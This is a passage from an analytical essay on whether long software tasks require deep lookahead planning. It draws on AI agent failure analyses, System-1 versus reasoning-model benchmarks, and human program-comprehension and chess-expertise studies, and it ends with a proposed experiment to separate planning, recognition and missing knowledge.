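Even that experiment wouldn't measure depth by itself. A hazard could rise within a task because an early design choice starts to cause trouble, or because the agent has to keep track of more and more details. Researchers would need to look at what went wrong to tell these apart.

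### How agents fail

Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failed runs and assigned each to one category:

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

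Poor planning accounts for 19% of o1's failures. With so few runs, the true share could be between about 9% and 35%. o1 most often failed by submitting an answer without checking it or before it had seen all the relevant code. A rule such as "test before submitting" would prevent many of these failures without requiring o1 to plan ahead.

The planning category is also a poor match for decision depth. It covers plans that looked unworkable in themselves and tools that couldn't do the job. A design that seemed sensible but caused trouble three hours later might instead be classed as wrong reasoning or early submission. The models are also old. o1's horizon was about 39 minutes, so its failures are weak evidence of what goes wrong in a task of several days.

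*OSWORLD 2.0* examined newer models and longer tasks. Its agents could generally operate the software and write code, but they lost track of instructions, missed new information and submitted work without checking it. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while an agent was acting on an earlier message, and the agent kept following its old plan. Nobody could have predicted the new message, so avoiding this mistake takes attention and a good record of the current rules rather than a forecast.

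The benchmark also includes something like a time-use study of agents, in which each five-step window of a run is labeled by activity. The most common activities were finding things on the screen (15.5%), working out how a tool behaves (13.8%) and extracting information (12.8%). Carrying out actions took 10.1% and checking results 9.8%. Every model spent less than 7% on recovering from errors and repairing them. So agents, like people, mostly spend their steps finding out what they are working with, even though they read faster. Like the editor logs, these labels don't show how much planning happened along the way.

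### Which decisions need extended reasoning?

Another approach is to prevent models from reasoning at length and see which decisions get worse. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that choose among given options in a single forward pass, or one run through the network without writing any text first. It calls these System-1 models, after the psychological term for fast, automatic judgment. It compares them with ordinary language models, including some that always reason before answering, on tasks such as recognizing phishing messages and judging whether a patch fixes a bug.

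Some kinds of decision suffered much more than others:

| Kind of decision | Best System-1 model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Processing batches of items | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| Retrieval | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Dialogue | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Code | 68.9% | 82.0% |
| Forecasting | 48.3% | 61.6% |

The small gap in retrieval fits what newcomers do in an unfamiliar codebase. Choosing which search result to open is a similar decision, and a fast judgment seems nearly as good as a slow one. The larger gap in forecasting is less surprising because forecasts depend on later events. But the gap for code is just as large, which is a reason not to assume that the small decisions in programming are all easy.

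The reasoning models in the table are also stronger in general, so reasoning explains only part of the gaps. A fairer test is to compare the same model with and without reasoning. With up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy across all these kinds of decision rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but the model also became overconfident and its probability estimates got worse.

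Chen and colleagues then had models make whole series of decisions in settings that included web shops, coding and games. Three models that had chosen correctly in 67.8% of recorded single steps succeeded in only 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of these attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors may build up, since a wrong action changes every later situation.

If every step had to be right, a model with 67.8% accuracy per step would complete ten steps only 2% of the time. A success rate of 26.5% suggests that many wrong steps do no lasting harm, although the recorded steps may have been harder than those in the longer tasks. Decision depth could explain why models with equal accuracy have different success rates, if one makes its mistakes where they can't be undone, but the difference could also arise because one is better at recovering from mistakes.

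Gemma-4-31B, which also answered without writing out any reasoning, had the highest success rate, at 32.9%. This doesn't show that planning is unnecessary, even for the tasks it completed, because a network may evaluate later steps internally during a single pass. Chen and colleagues also didn't report results on these tasks for the strongest reasoning models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. The models they did test had less to decide than a developer would, because the test setup offered a list of candidates whenever a task called for a search term or a patch.

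## If planning takes little time, are the decisions shallow?

The inference from long tasks to deep planning has three parts:

1. A task takes a skilled person many hours.
2. So it contains many decisions.
3. So good choices require looking many steps ahead.

The task times are fairly reliable where METR has timed people, and less so for the longest tasks, where most are estimates. Inferring decisions from hours is also fairly safe. The students Ko and colleagues observed took an action about every 11 seconds, which would be around 1,300 actions in four hours. Even if waiting took up half the time and nine in ten actions were automatic, about 65 choices would remain.

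The inference that a task with many decisions requires thinking far ahead is much weaker, because the number of decisions doesn't determine how far ahead someone must think to make any of them. The invoice job has sixty steps, none of which requires thinking far ahead, while the clinic's database has only twelve steps but includes one choice that does.

A weaker version of the inference may still hold. Suppose each hour of work independently has a 10% chance of containing a choice that requires long lookahead. The chance of at least one such choice is 34% for a four-hour task (1 − 0.9⁴), 57% for eight hours and 99% for a 40-hour week. Long tasks would then usually contain such a choice, even though nine hours in ten contained none. The 10% is invented, and measuring the real figure would require identifying these choices in real tasks.

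The time people spend planning is also a poor guide to the depth of their decisions, so a few minutes of planning does not show that the decisions are shallow.

### A budget for four hours

A rough budget for a four-hour task in an unfamiliar codebase shows how much room there is for planning. It makes these assumptions:

- Context acquisition takes 80 minutes, the average extra time that METR's four contractors needed compared with maintainers.
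- Typing takes 16 minutes, the middle of the 8 to 23 minutes estimated earlier for a 50-line change.
- Blocked waiting takes 24 minutes. This is the invented case of twelve five-minute test runs in which the developer fills part of each wait with necessary reading.
- Deliberate planning takes 6 minutes in the low case and 82 in the high case. These are the ends of the lower half of the range from 6 to 158 minutes.
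- Every minute counts only once. The remaining time goes to other comprehension, such as reading the code around the change and working out what a test result means.

For someone who knows the code, the budget drops the 80 minutes of context acquisition and leaves everything else the same.

| Minutes | Newcomer, low | Newcomer, high | Insider, low | Insider, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context acquisition | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
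| Other comprehension | 114 | 38 | 114 | 38 |
| Typing | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Blocked waiting | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Deliberate planning | 6 | 82 | 6 | 82 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | 160 | 160 |
| Planning's share | 2.5% | 34% | 4% | 51% |

In the high case, planning rises from a third of the time to half when an insider does the task, even though the insider makes the same decisions and spends the same number of minutes on them. Planning's share therefore depends on how much other work the task requires of the person doing it.

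Apart from planning itself, the least certain assumption is the fixed 80 minutes. If unfamiliarity instead made the whole task take ten times as long, only 24 of the 240 minutes would remain for other work, and the high case would be impossible unless people did most of their planning while learning the codebase.

Insiders keep reading the program, which is a reason to leave time for other comprehension in their budget. In *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck observed 30 professional programmers who studied an airline database program of about 800 lines and, at least a week later, made two changes to it. The programmers opened 75% of the files while studying the program, 46% during the first change and 39% during the second. Most of the drop between the two changes came from documentation files, where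 the share opened fell from 38% to 15%. For files containing the program's working code, the share hardly changed, at 57% and 55%. The researchers counted files rather than minutes, so the programmers may still have spent much less time in each one.

### A short choice can settle hours of work

A choice made in a few minutes can determine what happens in the following hours, which is the most direct objection to judging its depth by the time it took. *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding* (LaToza, Garlan and colleagues, 2007) gives a good example from a laboratory study. Thirteen developers had an hour and a half for each of two design problems in jEdit, a 54,720-line text editor that was new to nearly all of them. One problem concerned the status bar, which shows the cursor's position. When a user switched files, the program updated the bar six or seven times.

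Of the ten less experienced developers, four removed updates they considered unnecessary, one began a class to log the updates, and five changed nothing. Removing an update was risky because other features, such as scrolling, relied on the same code. The three developers the researchers called experts all added a switch that turned updates off while the file was changing. This was the only approach that could reduce the updates to one, and none of the other ten proposed it. The idea takes seconds to state, but it made the difference between a promising hour and a half of work and a largely wasted one.

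The two groups are less distinct than they appear. One expert had three years of industry experience, the same as two of the "novices", and the researchers classed him as an expert partly because his changes on one task matched those of the other experts.

Even so, a choice can matter a great deal without being deep. A developer who copies a database before altering it may save days of work, but only has to think one step ahead, to the alteration failing. The jEdit developers also mainly had to foresee that removing an update could break another feature. So a quickly planned decision with large consequences may be deep, but the size of the consequences doesn't prove it. Evidence of depth would be a consequence that appears several steps later and that the developer could have predicted.

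### Is comprehension a search of its own?

Some theories of program comprehension imply that the budget counts much of the thinking in the wrong row. In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) traces these theories to a 1978 essay by Ruven Brooks, who proposed that programmers understand a program by successively refining hypotheses about how it works. On this view, someone takes a long time to understand code because they are struggling to find the right hypothesis. In Brooks's fuller account from 1983, a programmer forms a first guess as soon as any information is available, then tests it against cues in the code that Brooks called beacons. For example, a loop that swaps neighboring values suggests that the program is sorting something.

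Letovsky found similar behavior by recording professional programmers thinking aloud. *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987) reports that they typically asked questions and conjectured facts about the code. According to Wyrich, Letovsky thought programmers read code opportunistically, using whatever cues turn up to work from the program's purpose to the code or from the code to its purpose.

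If understanding code consists of choosing hypotheses and ways to test them, the 114 minutes of other comprehension in the low case could include many decisions, but a long series of decisions can still be shallow. A developer who wants to know why a program rejects certain dates might suspect the format, then the time zone, then a limit on the year. Testing twenty such guesses at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, and the developer never has to think beyond the next result.

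Comprehension involves lookahead when a reader uses what they learn to predict how a later change would turn out. LaToza and colleagues recorded an example in the other jEdit problem, which concerned folding, a feature that lets a user hide a section of text. Two minutes in, one of the experts noticed that many parts of the program used the method and complained that it would be hard to identify them all. An observer would have labeled those seconds as reading, but the expert was estimating how much work a change would take before he had started it. The 6 minutes in the low case are therefore probably too few. The researchers can't say how often this happened, because their definitions of the activities weren't reliable enough for counting.

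### Recognizing a move instead of calculating it

Experts may spend little time on a deep choice because they recognize the answer. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) recounts Adriaan de Groot's classic finding that there were no gross differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they searched. Masters thought of the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent considerable time on the consequences of bad moves.

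Chase and Simon showed chess positions from real games to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, and that after years of practice they quickly perceive what they once had to reason out slowly and consciously.

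The folding problem produced a similar contrast. A method called getFoldLevel seemed only to look up a value but also changed the program's state. A developer with more than ten years of experience saw within a minute that it was updating a cache, a store of results kept for reuse. After 38 minutes on the task, ten of them spent reading this method, a less experienced developer still hadn't seen it change anything. Another was explaining it statement by statement after 51 minutes. A time-use study would have recorded very different amounts of time spent on comprehension for the same insight.

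The depth of a choice depends on what the person making it knows. A choice is shallow for someone who recognizes the answer, even if others would have to calculate far ahead to find it. The skilled newcomer in METR's ratings will probably recognize a cache but not a workaround that exists only in this project, so general design choices should be shallower for them than choices that depend on the project's history.

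Recognition also doesn't seem to explain all of expertise. In the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues studied, practice in the laboratory made players search deeper, but their judgment of positions before searching got slightly worse by the researchers' measure. That judgment did improve among people who played on their phones, who had started from a lower level. The laboratory players had only five sessions of a new game, so their results may not apply to programmers with ten years of experience.

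### Paying for a choice later

A developer who plans too little may have to redo work later. That rework goes into editing, testing and reading, so planning would take up a small share of the total time because the developer made a deep decision badly.

One of the jEdit experts spent 23 minutes, a quarter of his time on the problem, on a change to the status bar that he had to discard. At that rate, a four-hour task would include an hour of discarded work.

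But rework points to a deep decision only if the developer could have foreseen the failure with what they knew at the time. LaToza and colleagues describe developers as gambling on information they didn't yet have. This expert correctly predicted that his change would never work, but for the wrong reasons. Reading another method might have helped him more than thinking longer about the same facts.

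Measuring rework also misses bad decisions that people make out of caution. Three of the less experienced developers came close to the better solutions to the folding problem and then dropped them. One had moved the code to a more suitable place, but took a bug as a sign that he was violating some hidden requirement. Abandoning a good idea takes little time, so time records would show little planning or rework.

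### When long deliberation means missing knowledge

All these objections suggest that decisions may be deeper than the planning time implies. But decisions can also be shallower than it implies, because people deliberate for a long time when they lack a fact that would settle the question.

The jEdit developers often found code they couldn't explain and had to decide whether the original programmers had overlooked something or had a good reason. They risked introducing a bug if they assumed an oversight, and gave up the change if they assumed a reason. After 35 minutes on the folding problem, one expert wondered why anyone who knew the right answer would put the code in the wrong place and leave a comment about it. He thought this was unlike the original programmers, so he kept looking for a hidden reason, though a maintainer could probably have answered his question in one sentence. Two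 minutes later he found another of their poor choices and changed his mind about them.

In the budget's high case, a newcomer might spend 50 of the 82 planning minutes on questions like this. An insider would need only the other 32 minutes of planning and would finish in 110 minutes instead of 160, so planning would take 29% of their time rather than 51%. The newcomer would spend more than twice as long planning to make the same decisions.

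Russek and colleagues found that chess players think longer where a deeper search pays off. Both players see the whole board, so missing facts about the position can't explain the extra time. A programmer in an unfamiliar codebase may pause because they lack facts about the code, so a long pause there is weaker evidence that they are thinking several steps ahead.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

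Researchers could test these explanations by timing the same developers with and without the context they need. The researchers would write pairs of four-hour tasks that require similar amounts of reading and coding. One task in each pair would include an early choice whose consequences appear several steps later, such as how to store the clinic's bookings. The other would include only choices whose results appear immediately.

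Each developer would complete a deep task and a shallow task with context supplied, and a deep task and a shallow task without it, all four in different codebases. Nobody would repeat a task, because they would remember the solution. The researchers would randomly assign codebases to conditions for each developer.

Giving developers context takes more than handing out documents. LaToza and colleagues gave half of their participants a diagram of jEdit's architecture and saw no difference between how the two halves worked. It would be better to give developers an hour's introduction before the timed task and let them ask a maintainer questions during it. The maintainer would be allowed to explain why a line of code exists but not to recommend a design.

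The researchers would also interrupt developers at random moments to ask how far ahead they were thinking. The wording matters because, in the jEdit study, the prompt "what are you trying to do?" led some people to talk about their goals instead of what they had found out. That study's researchers later thought "what are you thinking about?" would have worked better. The interviewer could then ask for the furthest step ahead the developer had considered. People may underreport this, as the players of four-in-a-row seem to have done, so the study should also record whether they made the right early choice. Since the question may prompt people to look ahead, some developers should work without interruptions for comparison.

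| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Context shortens planning by about the same amount on deep and shallow tasks, and little planning remains | Most planning made up for missing knowledge |
| With context, people still plan longer on deep tasks, and they choose well | They look ahead |
| People choose well on deep tasks within a minute and report considering no later steps | They recognize the right choice |
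| People plan briefly on deep tasks, choose badly and redo their work | The decision was deeper than their planning |

With 34 developers, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect half as large as the effect's standard deviation across developers. The developers would work up to 544 hours in total, about a fifth of the time METR recorded for its first paper.

Researchers could still mistake fast lookahead for recognition, since a developer may think several steps ahead in a few seconds and not remember doing so. To tell the two apart, they could include some tasks where the familiar pattern no longer helps, as Chase and Simon did with random chess boards. For example, a clinic's database might look as if it should keep every version of a booking, but a later step requires erasing all trace of patients who cancel. Only developers who followed the pattern without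 thinking through the later steps would keep everything and have to redo their work.
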